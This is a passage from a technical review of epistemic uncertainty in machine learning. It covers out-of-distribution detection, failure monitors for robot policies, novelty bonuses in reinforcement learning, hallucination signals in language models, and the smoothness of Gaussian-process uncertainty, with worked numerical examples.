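- A diffusion model trained on ImageNet did reasonably well on iNaturalist but failed badly on Textures. It could often reconstruct noisy textures accurately without having trained on any.

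Researchers have tried to repair density scores since at least 2019. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) lists several repairs, including likelihood ratios and corrections for image complexity. Zhang and Wischik, in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, argue that the likelihood ratio is the principled method rather than a fix. Their view agrees with Bayes' rule, but the ratio still requires some assumption about the unfamiliar inputs.

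In *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, Kim (2026) disturbs each input before computing its likelihood, and does so more strongly the less the input resembles a stored collection of familiar examples. Familiar inputs then receive higher likelihoods than unfamiliar ones, as expected. The same happens when the flow receives only meaningless noise in place of the original image, which suggests that the method's success comes mostly from the comparison with stored examples and little from the density model.

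### When confidence on an unfamiliar input is correct

Many users don't mind whether an input is new, so long as the answer is right. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that a safety monitor should be judged by how well it discards wrong predictions. In their experiments, comparing monitors by how well they detected novelty did not identify the one that caught the most errors. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which applies these ideas to landing aircraft by camera, also notes that a model can succeed on unfamiliar inputs and fail on familiar ones.

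Li and colleagues agree with much of this. Engineers design convolutional networks so that moving an object across the picture barely changes the prediction, and they add altered copies of images to the training data for similar reasons. If a network ignores a harmless change, its predictions cannot reveal that change. D'Angelo and Henning describe a related trade-off in Bayesian models, where prior knowledge that improves generalisation can lower uncertainty away from the data. For example, a model built to assume that electricity demand repeats every week can confidently predict next month's demand, although next month lies outside its data.

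Some apparent failures of novelty detection are harmless if the goal is to withhold doubtful answers. *When Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026) examines networks trained on partly wrong labels. About 93% of the familiar images that these networks misclassified were misclassified with low confidence, and those images had scores in the same range as foreign images. A novelty detector confuses the two groups, but a monitor for doubtful answers should withhold the answers for both.

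This reply works for covariate shift, where a right answer exists, but not for semantic shift, where confidence in any known label is misplaced.

### Sets of probabilities from nearby training data

Most credal methods build their sets of plausible distributions from models trained on the same data, so they have the same problems as ensembles. In *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026) instead build the set from the training examples closest to the input. They also discuss Li and colleagues' criticism.

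Their method compares the features of a new input with those of every training example. Each example gets a weight between 0 and 1, which is high if its features are close. The total weight is the evidence e(x), and each class's share of it gives a local estimate p̂ of the class probabilities. The credal set then contains every distribution p that satisfies

*KL(p̂ ‖ p) ≤ ln(1/α) / e(x)*

where KL measures how far p is from p̂, and α sets how plausible a distribution must be. Suppose there are two classes, the local estimate is (0.9, 0.1) and α is 0.95, the value in their tests.

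| Evidence near the input | Range for the leading class |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.89 to 0.91 |
| 1 | 0.78 to 0.97 |
| 0.01 | 0.002 to 1.00 |

When there is little evidence near an input, almost any distribution over the classes is plausible, however lopsided the local estimate, so the credal set of plausible distributions is wide. On increasingly corrupted images of blood cells, these sets widened considerably as accuracy fell, while those of other credal methods barely changed. When used to detect inputs unfamiliar to a network trained on CIFAR-10, they achieved an AUROC of 0.931 for CIFAR-100 and 0.980 for house numbers, compared with 0.918 and 0.971 for the credal wrapper. Löhr and colleagues also stress that a good average can hide catastrophic individual losses. Average detection scores give no assurance about inputs that an adversary chooses.

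In response to the criticism, they write that they "do not claim to resolve this issue", but they point out that the score compares the input with the training data, which disagreement among ensemble members does not. This is a fair answer to the charge that label uncertainty ignores where an input comes from, but it doesn't address the problem of missing features, because there would be plenty of evidence near a dog whose features match those of a cat.

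The method also doesn't fully avoid contraction. The evidence is a sum over training examples, so if the average weight at a distant input is one in a million, the evidence there is 0.05 with 50,000 examples and 50 with 50 million. The set at that input would shrink as the training data grew, unless someone narrowed the range within which examples count as close.

### New, wrong or worth labelling?

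Three questions are easy to confuse: whether an input is new, whether the model's answer is likely to be wrong, and whether labeling the input would improve the model.

| Input | New? | Answer likely wrong? | Label useful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smudged number, either 41 or 11 | No | Yes | Hardly |
| Stop sign in an unusual blur, read correctly | Yes | No | Hardly |
| Common disease that the network has learned badly | No | Yes | Yes |
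| Disease missing from the training data | Yes | Yes | Yes, if more cases will follow |

*Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) derives the ideal score for detecting novelty, predicting errors and choosing which data to collect. For novelty, it is the ratio p_out(x)/p_in(x), which doesn't depend on the labels or the model. For errors, it is the expected loss at the input, including both the aleatoric and epistemic parts. For data collection, it is the expected reduction in error over all future inputs after the model is retrained with the new label.

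Epistemic uncertainty at an input is different from all of these. In an exact Bayesian model, mutual information is the expected *regret*, the extra log loss that comes from not knowing the right hypothesis. For the two nearly certain and opposite hypotheses in the first section, knowing the right one would lower the expected loss by 0.637 nats. Mutual information therefore measures how much the prediction could improve, which can be zero even for an unfamiliar input.

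To see whether this matters in practice, Paplhám and colleagues ranked fourteen methods on each task. They needed to know the true regret, so they used datasets in which many people had labelled each image, including about fifty labels for every CIFAR-10 test image. On CIFAR-10, the ranking by regret correlated only weakly with the rankings by near-OOD detection (0.18) and far-OOD detection (0.04). The near and far rankings agreed closely with each other (0.92), so noise probably doesn't explain the weak correlations. The correlations with regret were higher, at 0.64 and 0.47, on a dataset of faces with estimated ages. Other loss functions also brought the CIFAR-10 rankings closer together.

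Withholding likely errors matches epistemic uncertainty much better on current datasets. On CIFAR-10, the ranking of methods on this task had a correlation of 0.96 with their ranking by regret, because the inputs with the highest total error were mostly those with the highest regret. A method's success at detecting new inputs is thus weak evidence that it estimates epistemic uncertainty well, although researchers commonly use it for that purpose.

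The best measure of disagreement also depends on the task. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, compared mutual information with a measure that responds only when hypotheses favour different labels. For the predictions (0.99, 0.01) and (0.6, 0.4), which both favour the first label, this measure is zero, while the mutual information is 0.14 nats. Mutual information was better at detecting foreign images, with an AUROC of 0.860 against 0.762 for a CIFAR-10 ensemble tested on CIFAR-100. The label-based measure was better at choosing which images to label. Hofman and colleagues suggest that labels help most where hypotheses disagree about the answer, while differences in confidence also help detect foreign images.

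Even knowing the regret exactly would be a poor guide to which data to collect. Paplhám and colleagues chose images for labelling by picking those on which a model's true regret was highest. On most of their microscopy, plankton and tree datasets, this worked about as well as choosing images at random, or worse. On the faces it beat random choice, but ordinary uncertainty scores generally did better. An image can have high regret because it is unusual, and labelling it then does little to improve predictions on other images.

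## Does the signal work in robots, reinforcement learning and language models?

Novelty can be a less reliable sign of error for a robot than for an image classifier. A classifier gives one answer per picture, and comparing it with the label shows immediately whether it is right. A robot makes hundreds of small movements before anyone can tell whether it has succeeded, and a movement that no demonstrator made may still work.

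### Reading uncertainty from a robot policy

A vision-language-action model takes camera images, the robot's joint positions and an instruction such as "put the bowl on the plate", and outputs the next few movements. Developers usually build one by fine-tuning a pretrained vision-language model on human demonstrations. Many recent models give no probabilities for their actions. Some output the movements directly, while others use flow matching, which gradually turns random noise into a plausible sequence of movements.

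A flow-matching policy run several times with different noise can produce widely varying movements even when the input is familiar. Suppose a mug has two handles, and the demonstrators used either one. Half of the sampled movements then go 5 cm to the left and half go 5 cm to the right, so their standard deviation is 5 cm, although the demonstrations cover the mug well. This spread is aleatoric. To isolate epistemic uncertainty, one has to keep the noise fixed and vary the model.

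Lee and Har (2026), in *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, do this without training a second model. They make four copies of the policy and add small random changes to some of the weights. The original and the copies receive the same images, instruction and noise, and the variance across their movements is the uncertainty score. The robot carries out only the original's movements. The idea is that small changes to the weights should barely affect the movements where the demonstrations firmly determine what to do. Like Monte Carlo dropout, the method explores only weights close to a single solution.

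Lee and Har tested it on a policy called π0.5 in twelve sets of simulated household tasks, with 500 runs each. They moved objects, changed the surroundings, or altered the objects' colour, texture or size. AUROC here is the chance that a failed run gets a higher score than a successful one. The last column comes from a real robot arm that had learned to put a green cup in a box and was then tested with a black one.

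| Score | What it measures | Simulation, average AUROC | Real robot, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering | Distance from familiar features | 0.625 | 0.822 |
| Random network distillation | Novelty of features | 0.736 | 0.948 |
| Sampling | Variance of sampled movements | 0.814 | 0.803 |
| Action entropy | Entropy of sampled hand positions | 0.843 | 0.716 |
| Perturbation | Disagreement among altered copies | 0.866 | 0.862 |

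Perturbation beat sampling in all twelve sets. However, action entropy, which also relies on movements sampled from one unaltered policy, beat perturbation in six of them. The simulations are therefore only modest evidence that epistemic uncertainty predicts failure better than the spread of a policy's own actions.

The two novelty scores were erratic. Random network distillation ranged from 0.968 in one set to 0.542 in another, and the 0.968 is based on only 11 failures. Lee and Har point out that successful runs can also have unusual internal features. A robot reaching for a bowl in a new place will produce unusual features whether or not it grasps the bowl.

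Novelty was the best predictor of failure on the real robot, in a test of just 50 runs, 20 of which failed. Lee and Har suggest that novelty and failure are more strongly correlated when there is only one task. The perturbation method also needed tuning, because the best strength was 0.6 in simulation but 0.1 on the real arm, where a strength of 0.3 gave an AUROC of 0.400. Choosing the strength took ten recorded failures, so the method needs examples of failure even though it needs no training.

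The simulated scores may all be somewhat inflated, because failed runs tend to be longer. Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues (2026), in *Streaming Failure Forecasting*, found that every failed run in their own simulations lasted until the time limit. In one set of tasks, a detector using only elapsed time would have caught every failure with a false-alarm rate of about 10%. Lee and Har score each run by its highest value, and a longer run has more chances to reach a high one. If the score were pure noise, independent from step to step, and failed runs lasted twice as long as successful ones, the AUROC would be 0.67. Run length affects every method in the table, so the comparison between methods is more reliable than the absolute numbers.

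### Two policies, or one with a Gaussian process

Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, make a small ensemble by fine-tuning the same pretrained policy twice, with the data in a different order each time. They follow one policy's path from noise to movement and measure how differently the two policies would shift it at each step. In theory, a weighted sum of the squared differences measures how far apart the two policies' distributions over movements are.

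They compared this score with two novelty detectors trained on the same data. In the real-robot tests, they put unfamiliar objects, such as fruit or a pan, in the background. Across all their tests, the ensemble raised no alarm on 81% of successful runs, against 58% and 54% for the novelty detectors. Its balanced accuracy (the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes left alone) was 72%, eight percentage points above the best alternative but still far from reliable. Going from two policies to four raised balanced accuracy from 73% to 78% on the real robot, and replacing the second policy with a randomly perturbed copy lowered it to 68%.

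Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026), in *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*, asked in October whether the second policy is necessary. They pass the training demonstrations through one finished policy, store its internal features, and apply the variance formula for a Gaussian process with a squared-exponential kernel. The formula requires no labels, so nothing needs training. They compute one version of the score from the features of the vision-language part of the policy, and the other from those of the part that generates movements.

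The table shows results for a small policy called SmolVLA on ten long simulated tasks. The first column is the rank correlation between a task's average uncertainty and its failure rate. The other columns show how much success improves when a stronger policy takes over the most uncertain cases. A score of 0 is no better than choosing cases at random, and 1 is as good as choosing them with perfect hindsight.

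| Score | Correlation with failure | Handover gain, all cases | Handover gain, within tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-policy ensemble | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| Gaussian process, vision-language features | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Gaussian process, movement features | 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.11 |
| Number of demonstrations per task | 0.82 | 0.52 | 0 |

The single-policy scores match the ensemble, but so does a count of how many demonstrations each task had. At first the policy had seen demonstrations of only three of the ten tasks, and it almost always failed the other seven, so a score could do well just by recognising those three. Within a task, where the count is useless, no score did much better than chance. This is partly because the policy often succeeded in one run and failed in the next from the same starting position, which no score based on the starting position can predict.

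Keller and colleagues altered the inputs to get clearer differences within tasks. The movement version detected altered starting scenes and instructions with an average AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.80 for the ensemble. It predicted failures with an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.75 for the ensemble. The changes it detected best were not always the most harmful. It detected a single typo in the instruction with an AUROC of 0.97, but a 90-degree turn of the target object with only 0.66. Some changes that it detected almost perfectly lowered the success rate by less than 20 percentage points, while some scene changes that it detected only moderately well lowered it by about 40.

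The method's clearest advantage is speed. Over 15 rounds of choosing new demonstrations, it took about 15 minutes of computing time, compared with 15 hours for the ensemble. The policies it helped to train succeeded 65.7% of the time, compared with 61.9% for the ensemble's choices and 54.7% for random ones. Three repetitions are too few to tell whether the method's choices were better than the ensemble's. Keller and colleagues tested one small policy, only in simulation.

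### Failures on familiar ground

Some failures have little to do with novelty. *OGAM* (2026) describes a monitor that checks whether a policy attends to the object named in the instruction. For four policies, it caught between 87% and 100% of failures. In most of the failures it didn't catch, the policy attended to the right object but physically missed it, which can happen even in an ordinary scene.

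A monitor trained on recorded failures could in principle learn to recognise these cases too. In Mahato and Ren (2026), *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, a simple classifier reads the internal activations of the OpenVLA policy. When a black rectangle covered part of the camera image, the classifier separated the steps just before a failure from earlier ones with an AUROC of 0.972. A score based on how much the policy's actions varied when the image was slightly shifted did no better than guessing (0.496). But the classifier was fitted and tested on the same tasks and starting positions. Its AUROC fell to 0.689 when the researchers displaced the image instead of covering part of it, and it gave 3.32 warnings per run on unaltered images.

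Mahato and Ren also shifted the colours, and all 100 runs succeeded. With the original colours, 43 of 100 runs had failed, so the success may reflect something other than robustness to a harmless novelty.

Learned monitors can themselves become less accurate when the task or policy is unfamiliar. Jadhav and colleagues replayed 434 recorded runs of four policies on real robot arms, switching the task or the policy without giving the monitor any indication of the change. The monitor's AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.536. Refitting only its last layer after each run, using whether the run had succeeded, raised it to 0.656. In their simulations, a plain novelty score did best in the main comparison of monitors on one set of tasks (0.805), but did worse than the monitor without refitting on another (0.629 against 0.663).

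### Novelty as a danger and as a reward

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. It estimates the value of each state, which is the total reward it can expect from there, with later rewards counting for less. This estimate may be badly wrong for a state the agent has never visited. That is a reason to visit the state during training, when the agent may find a reward it would otherwise never find, and to avoid it afterwards.

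The same formula covers both cases: *estimated value + β × uncertainty*. Suppose a familiar corridor has a value of 5 and no uncertainty, and an unfamiliar one has a value of 4 and an uncertainty of 2. With β = 1, the unfamiliar corridor scores 6, so the agent explores it. With β = −1, it scores 2, so the agent chooses the familiar one.

Sedlmeier and colleagues measured this uncertainty with ten value estimates that share most of one network, each trained on a random fifth or so of the agent's experience. Their agent learned to walk from the left half of a small grid to a goal in the right half. To create unfamiliar inputs, they swapped the two sides. Throughout training, the ten estimates disagreed more on the swapped grid than on the original, and adding a fixed random network to each, as in Osband's method, widened the gap. With Monte Carlo dropout, uncertainty was sometimes lower on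 the swapped grid during training, so an alarm based on it could have rated that grid as more familiar than the original. These results are averages over 30 runs in a very simple environment.

### A model that contradicts itself

Many agents also learn a model of their environment, which predicts the next state and reward. Filos, Vértes and colleagues (2022) noticed in *Model-Value Inconsistency as a Signal for Epistemic Uncertainty* that such an agent can estimate the same value in several ways. It can use its direct estimate, or predict one step ahead and add the predicted reward to the estimated value of the next state, or predict two steps ahead, and so on.

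Suppose a state gives a reward of 1 at every step and the agent discounts future rewards by a factor of 0.9. The true value is 10, and looking one step ahead gives 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10. In an unfamiliar state, the direct estimate might be 4 while the one-step estimate is still 10. The standard deviation of the two estimates is 3, and this inconsistency is the uncertainty score, which can be computed without an ensemble.

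In five video games with many levels, the inconsistency was low on levels the agent had trained on and higher on unseen ones. When the agent had trained on more levels, the inconsistency on unseen levels was lower and the agent played them better. The signal also helped with exploration. On a simulated walking task with small rewards removed, the basic agent scored 570 out of 1,000. Planning with the average of the different estimates scored 690, and adding a bonus for inconsistency scored 1,000. A bonus based on an ordinary ensemble of value estimates did about as well, at 980.

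A low score is weaker evidence than a high one, because estimates that agree may still share an error, whereas if they contradict each other, at least one must be wrong. In the example, a direct estimate of 20 and a predicted reward of 2 would be perfectly consistent even though the true value is 10.

### Random network distillation

An agent could also look for novelty by seeking situations it predicts badly. But an agent rewarded for failing to predict the next image would watch a television showing static forever, because random noise never becomes predictable. This "noisy-TV problem" comes from confusing aleatoric with epistemic uncertainty.

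Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, avoid mistaking randomness for novelty by predicting the outputs of an untrained network with random weights. A second network learns to reproduce those outputs on everything the agent has seen, and its squared error on a new input is the novelty score. The outputs contain no randomness, so with enough training the error can become small on any input. Burda and colleagues list four causes of prediction error: too little data, randomness in the target, a model too limited to fit the target, and training that fails to find a good fit. Their design removes the second and third causes but not the fourth.

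With this bonus, the best agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms on the first level of *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the best earlier methods without special help had found about half. Even with no reward from the game, the agent found more than half of the rooms. In one run, many of the peaks in the bonus came when the agent lost a life or narrowly escaped an enemy. Losing a life does little harm in a game, but the same bonus would give a physical robot a reason to seek out accidents.

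For years, researchers didn't know exactly what the error measures. *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference* (Zanger, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that for infinitely wide networks with K outputs, half the average squared error follows the same distribution as the variance across a deep ensemble of K + 1 separately trained networks. In this limit the variance doesn't depend on the labels, so both methods depend only on where the training inputs lie and on the kind of network. The paper also constructs a different target network for which the errors match the spread of an exact Bayesian posterior.

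The result gives random network distillation a theoretical basis, but it also implies that the method shares the weaknesses of ensembles. The result applies only to networks that do not learn new features during training, and real networks do learn them. An ensemble trained on a robot's task can therefore learn to ignore a pan in the background, while a network trained only to copy random outputs is not trained to ignore it. This may explain why the two methods behaved so differently in the tests by Römer and colleagues, where a detector based on random network distillation let only 54% of successful runs finish without a false alarm.

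### What is unfamiliar to a language model?

Researchers can count a robot's demonstrations, as Keller and colleagues did, but outsiders can rarely check whether something was in a large language model's training data, because the data are vast and most developers do not disclose them. Searching for an exact match would not help much, since almost any prompt of a few dozen words is new as text, even if everything it mentions appears thousands of times in the training data.

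An input can be unfamiliar in at least four ways. It may contain a name that is rare or absent in the training data, involve a fact that changed after the data were collected, or belong to a field that the data cover thinly. It may also combine familiar parts in an unfamiliar way, as when a robot in a familiar kitchen receives a familiar instruction that names objects the kitchen doesn't contain. In tests by Keller and colleagues, scores for the instruction alone and for each camera alone missed this mismatch completely, while the score for the movement features detected it with an AUROC of 1.00.

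For language models, the simplest signal is disagreement among several answers sampled from the same model. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) groups the answers by meaning before computing the entropy, because different wordings of the same answer should not count as disagreement. Ten answers that all mean "Paris" have an entropy of 0, and ten answers split evenly among five dates have an entropy of ln 5, or 1.61 nats.

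In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a leading open model for an obscure fact, the birthday of co-author Adam Kalai, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Each answer looked confident on its own, but the disagreement between them revealed the model's uncertainty.

Sampling measures one model's total uncertainty, which also rises when a question has many correct answers. A model asked for any prime number may give ten different correct answers. A more serious problem is that the entropy is 0 when the model repeats the same error every time. Farquhar and colleagues therefore present their method as a detector of arbitrary errors, not systematic ones.

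Facts that have changed are likely to cause errors of the second kind. Suppose a country elected a new prime minister after a model's training data ended. A question about who holds the office contains nothing unfamiliar, and every sample may name the former prime minister. A model with more recent data would give a different name, so comparing the two models can reveal the outdated answer, while resampling the first cannot. But models trained on much the same web pages will repeat the same popular myths, so comparing them can miss those errors. Measuring disagreement among models also takes a lot of computation, and the disagreement shrinks as models grow.

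### Signals inside the model

A third approach is to look for signs of recognition in the model's internal activations. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found directions in the activations of Google's Gemma 2 models that indicate whether the model recognises a name, such as that of a film, city or athlete. Strengthening the "unknown" direction made the model refuse questions about famous names, and strengthening the "known" direction made it invent details about names it would otherwise have declined to discuss.

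A language model can recognise a name without being able to answer a question about it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced what determines whether Claude 3.5 Haiku answers a question. Features that lead it to decline are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he did not write. The researchers attribute this to the familiar name switching off the default refusal, even though the model could not recall a suitable paper. When they weakened the features for a known answer, the model became less likely to guess. The signal for an unfamiliar entity worked correctly here, since Karpathy was familiar, but the model lacked a signal for an unfamiliar fact.

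Many robot policies contain a language model, so they allow a small comparison between internal states and word probabilities. In SmolVLA, the entropy of the language model's word predictions had almost no relation to which tasks the robot failed. Keller and colleagues found a rank correlation of −0.09, and Römer and colleagues found 0.10. A Gaussian process on the features of the instruction detected every reworded instruction, with an AUROC of 1.00. That was an easier test, because each of the ten tasks had a single fixed wording and any other was new. Requests to a chatbot vary much more, so the same method would have far more trouble telling a new wording from a new subject.

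### Three meanings of new, three meanings of failure

| Setting | What counts as new | What counts as failure | New but harmless | Familiar but failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot policy | A scene, object or instruction unlike the demonstrations | The task is unfinished when the run ends | Fruit in the background | The gripper misses an ordinary bowl |
| Reinforcement learning | A state the agent has rarely or never visited | Lost reward, including reward it never explored enough to find | An empty new room | A well-known enemy that the agent still cannot beat |
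| Language model | A rare name, a changed fact, a thinly covered field or an odd combination | A false answer | A new sentence about well-known facts | A popular myth |

The settings also differ in how soon anyone notices a failure. A robot's operator usually knows within minutes whether the cup is in the box, and can use the outcome to correct the monitor, as Jadhav and colleagues did. A reinforcement-learning agent receives its reward automatically, at least during training. Someone who asks a language model about an unfamiliar subject is often poorly equipped to notice a wrong answer.

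## Why might smooth uncertainty be a sign of good generalisation?

A monitor checks a model's uncertainty at one input at a time. Looking at how the uncertainty varies across a region of inputs may show what kind of solution the model has learned there.

Suppose two models learn to convert Celsius to Fahrenheit from the correct answers at 0, 10, 20 and so on up to 100 degrees. The first learns the linear rule, so it is about as certain at 15 degrees as at 10 or 20. The second in effect stores eleven separate answers. It is certain at those eleven temperatures and uncertain between them, so its uncertainty peaks in every gap. Someone who saw only the two uncertainty curves would probably expect the first model to be better at converting new temperatures.

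A peak in uncertainty between two training points means that hypotheses fitting both points still disagree there, so the points do little to determine the function between them. If there is no peak, the remaining hypotheses agree in the gap too, so the data also constrain the function where there are no training points. In an exact Bayesian model, such agreement is close to a definition of generalising. If the prior is right, the posterior variance at an input equals the expected squared error of the model's estimate of the function there. A low, even variance across a region therefore means a low expected error across it, including at unseen inputs.

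This version also exposes two weak points. The prior may be wrong, and the uncertainty people compute in practice may not match the posterior's.

Nobody seems to have made the argument in this general form. It is an inference from results on Gaussian processes, and a related argument is better documented in research on generative models.

### Peaks in a density

A generative model that memorises its training images puts a narrow peak of probability on each one. *Understanding and Mitigating Memorization in Generative Models via Sharpness of Probability Landscapes* (2024) measures how narrow these peaks are by the curvature of the log density. A Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.1 has a curvature of −100 at its peak, while one with a standard deviation of 1 has a curvature of −1. The paper treats large negative curvature as a sign that the model has memorised data points, and broad,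 smooth regions as a sign of better generalisation.

*Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026) examines how models shift from memorisation to generalisation as the training set grows. The model stores each example in its own minimum of an energy function when there are few examples, where low energy means high probability. With more examples, it memorises less and produces new samples more often. The energy function generally curves more sharply around memorised samples than around new ones.

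These results concern density, but D'Angelo and Henning suggest a way to connect them to uncertainty. They treat epistemic uncertainty as an energy function and sample inputs where it is low. If the uncertainty dips only at the training points, the samples will cluster around those points, as they do for a generative model that has memorised its data.

The analogy fails far from the data. Even a smooth density must decrease somewhere because it has to integrate to one, but uncertainty has no such constraint and can be low everywhere.

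### Smooth over inputs, over weights and over time

The argument is about how much the uncertainty changes from one input to the next while the trained model stays the same. Most writing on this kind of smoothness is about predictions rather than uncertainty. Rosca, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *A case for new neural network smoothness constraints*, argue that networks whose outputs change gradually with their inputs generalise better. They point out that weight decay, dropout and early stopping all encourage smoothness and have long been known to help generalisation. They also suggest that smoothness could explain double descent, in which test error falls, rises and then falls again as networks grow. In their explanation, the error rises when a network has just enough capacity to fit the data but not enough to fit it smoothly.

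However, smooth predictions don't guarantee smooth uncertainty. If a Gaussian process with mean zero is trained on two inputs labelled 0, it predicts 0 everywhere. But if its length scale is short, its variance rises from zero at the two inputs to nearly its maximum between them.

Smoothness over weights is a different property. Researchers call a solution a flat minimum if small changes to the weights barely raise the training loss, and many associate flat minima with good generalisation. But flatness can change while the function stays the same. Suppose a network computes u × v × x and the right answer is x, so any weights u and v whose product is 1 are perfect. With the loss (uv − 1)², the sum of the two second derivatives at such a minimum is 2(u² + v²). This is 4 at u = v = 1 and about 200 at u = 10 and v = 0.1. The second minimum is about 50 times as sharp, but the network's predictions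 are identical at both.

The two properties can still be connected through training. Gradient descent takes steps of finite size, so it drifts from the continuous downhill path. *On discretisation drift and smoothness regularisation in neural network training* (Rosca, 2023) found that this drift can make the learned function smoother over inputs.

Uncertainty also changes during training. In *Bayesian uncertainty estimation improves clinical decision making in medical AI agents* (2026), the spread of Monte Carlo dropout predictions fell to a minimum after about 30 to 50 passes through the data, then rose slowly as the network began to overfit. This happened for all eight medical findings the network was trained to detect. *A Bayesian Perspective on the Role of Epistemic Uncertainty for Delayed Generalization* (2026) studies grokking, in which a network fits its training data long before it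 does well on new data. In one simplified model, uncertainty peaks when the probability of the right answer passes one half. The peak comes at different times for training and test data, and the gap measures how long generalisation is delayed. Neither paper's curve shows whether uncertainty has peaks between neighbouring inputs.

### Two observations and four length scales

A Gaussian process with a squared-exponential kernel is simple enough to work through. Suppose the prior variance is 1 and there are two noise-free observations, at x = 0 and x = 1. The variance formula from the section on exact inference gives these values midway between the observations and at an unfamiliar input.

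| Length scale | Variance at x = 0.5 | Variance at x = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.996 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.97 |
| 10 | 0.000003 | 0.002 |

With a length scale of 0.2, the uncertainty rises sharply as soon as the input moves away from an observation, so the gap looks as unfamiliar as x = 3. With a length scale of 1, the model is nearly certain throughout the gap and uncertain at x = 3, which is what a monitor needs. With a length scale of 10, the uncertainty is smooth and the model is confident both in the gap and at x = 3. Its variance eventually rises, to 0.23 at x = 10 and almost 1 at x = 30.

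The textbook *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) describes the same pattern. With a short length scale, the uncertainty band is narrow near the observations and widens quickly between them. With a length scale of 5, the longest in the book, the fitted curve is so smooth that it misses several observations.

*ALABI* (2026), which uses Gaussian processes to replace slow likelihood calculations, comes closest to the smoothness argument. When the researchers limited the length scales to 0.01 or less, functions drawn from the posterior oscillated wildly, the uncertainty bands grew much wider, and the mean prediction deviated from the true function. They call this overfitting. With length scales of roughly 1.6 to 3, the predictions were smooth and well constrained.

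A very short length scale can also make uncertainty look even. At a length scale of 0.01, the variance is above 0.9 at about 97% of the inputs between 0 and 1, with a narrow dip at each observation. Someone who checked the uncertainty at a few random inputs would find it almost constant, although the model has no information about inputs away from its two data points. Uncertainty therefore has to be low as well as even to suggest good generalisation, and the comparison has to include the training points.

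### What the labels contribute

With fixed hyperparameters, the variance of a Gaussian process doesn't depend on the labels. Its smoothness can therefore be evidence that the model has learned a rule only if someone used the labels to choose the length scale.

Training error is no help in choosing, because without noise every length scale fits the labels exactly. The usual criterion is the marginal likelihood, the probability density that the model gave to the observed labels before seeing them. For n noise-free labels y and a matrix K of kernel values between the training inputs, its logarithm is

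*−½ yᵀK⁻¹y − ½ ln det K − (n/2) ln 2π*

In *GP Marginal Likelihood and Hyperparameters*, Rasmussen (2022) calls the first term the data fit and the second a complexity penalty. As the length scale grows, the first term tends to fall because smoother functions fit fewer sets of labels, and the second rises because the model is simpler. For example, with the labels 1 and 0.5, increasing the length scale from 1 to 10 lowers the first term from −0.51 to −12.8 and raises the second from 0.23 to 2.3, so the total falls sharply.

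The table gives the marginal likelihood for three pairs of labels at x = 0 and x = 1.

| Labels | Length scale 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0.5 | 0.085 | 0.091 | 0.120 | 0.000004 |
| 1 and −1 | 0.059 | 0.051 | 0.016 | about 10⁻⁸⁷ |
| 1 and 1 | 0.059 | 0.067 | 0.107 | 0.967 |

Each entry is the density of the first label times the density of the second given the first. After seeing a label of 1 at x = 0, the model with length scale 0.2 predicts 0 at x = 1, with a standard deviation of 1. With length scale 1 it predicts 0.61, with a standard deviation of 0.80, and the label of 0.5 fits well. With length scale 10 it predicts 0.995, with a standard deviation of 0.10, and the label is five standard deviations away. The marginal likelihood is high when the model can predict each label from the earlier ones, so it is a small test of generalisation.

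The marginal likelihood of the labels 1 and 0.5 is highest at a length scale of about 1.9, where the variance is 0.002 in the gap and 0.48 at x = 3. With the labels 1 and −1, the marginal likelihood keeps rising as the length scale shrinks towards zero, so the uncertainty peaks between the observations. The argument works in this setting because the uncertainty is smooth in the gap when neighbouring labels are similar and spiky when they are not.

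### When the labels mislead

According to Rasmussen, the marginal likelihood balances fit and complexity automatically, which avoids overfitting. In his example, a short length scale can fit the data almost exactly, but the marginal likelihood doesn't favour it. With very few observations, the marginal likelihood often does favour such a close fit.

Topa and Honkela (2012), in *Gaussian process modelling of multiple short time series*, generated 1,000 datasets of each of several sizes, starting at five points, from a smooth curve with added noise. In practically all of the smallest datasets, maximum likelihood gave a length scale that was too short for the spacing of the points. In one dataset of seven points, about 1.83 apart, it gave a length scale of about 0.9 and a noise variance of 0.005. The true noise variance was 0.09, so the model had fitted noise as if it were signal.

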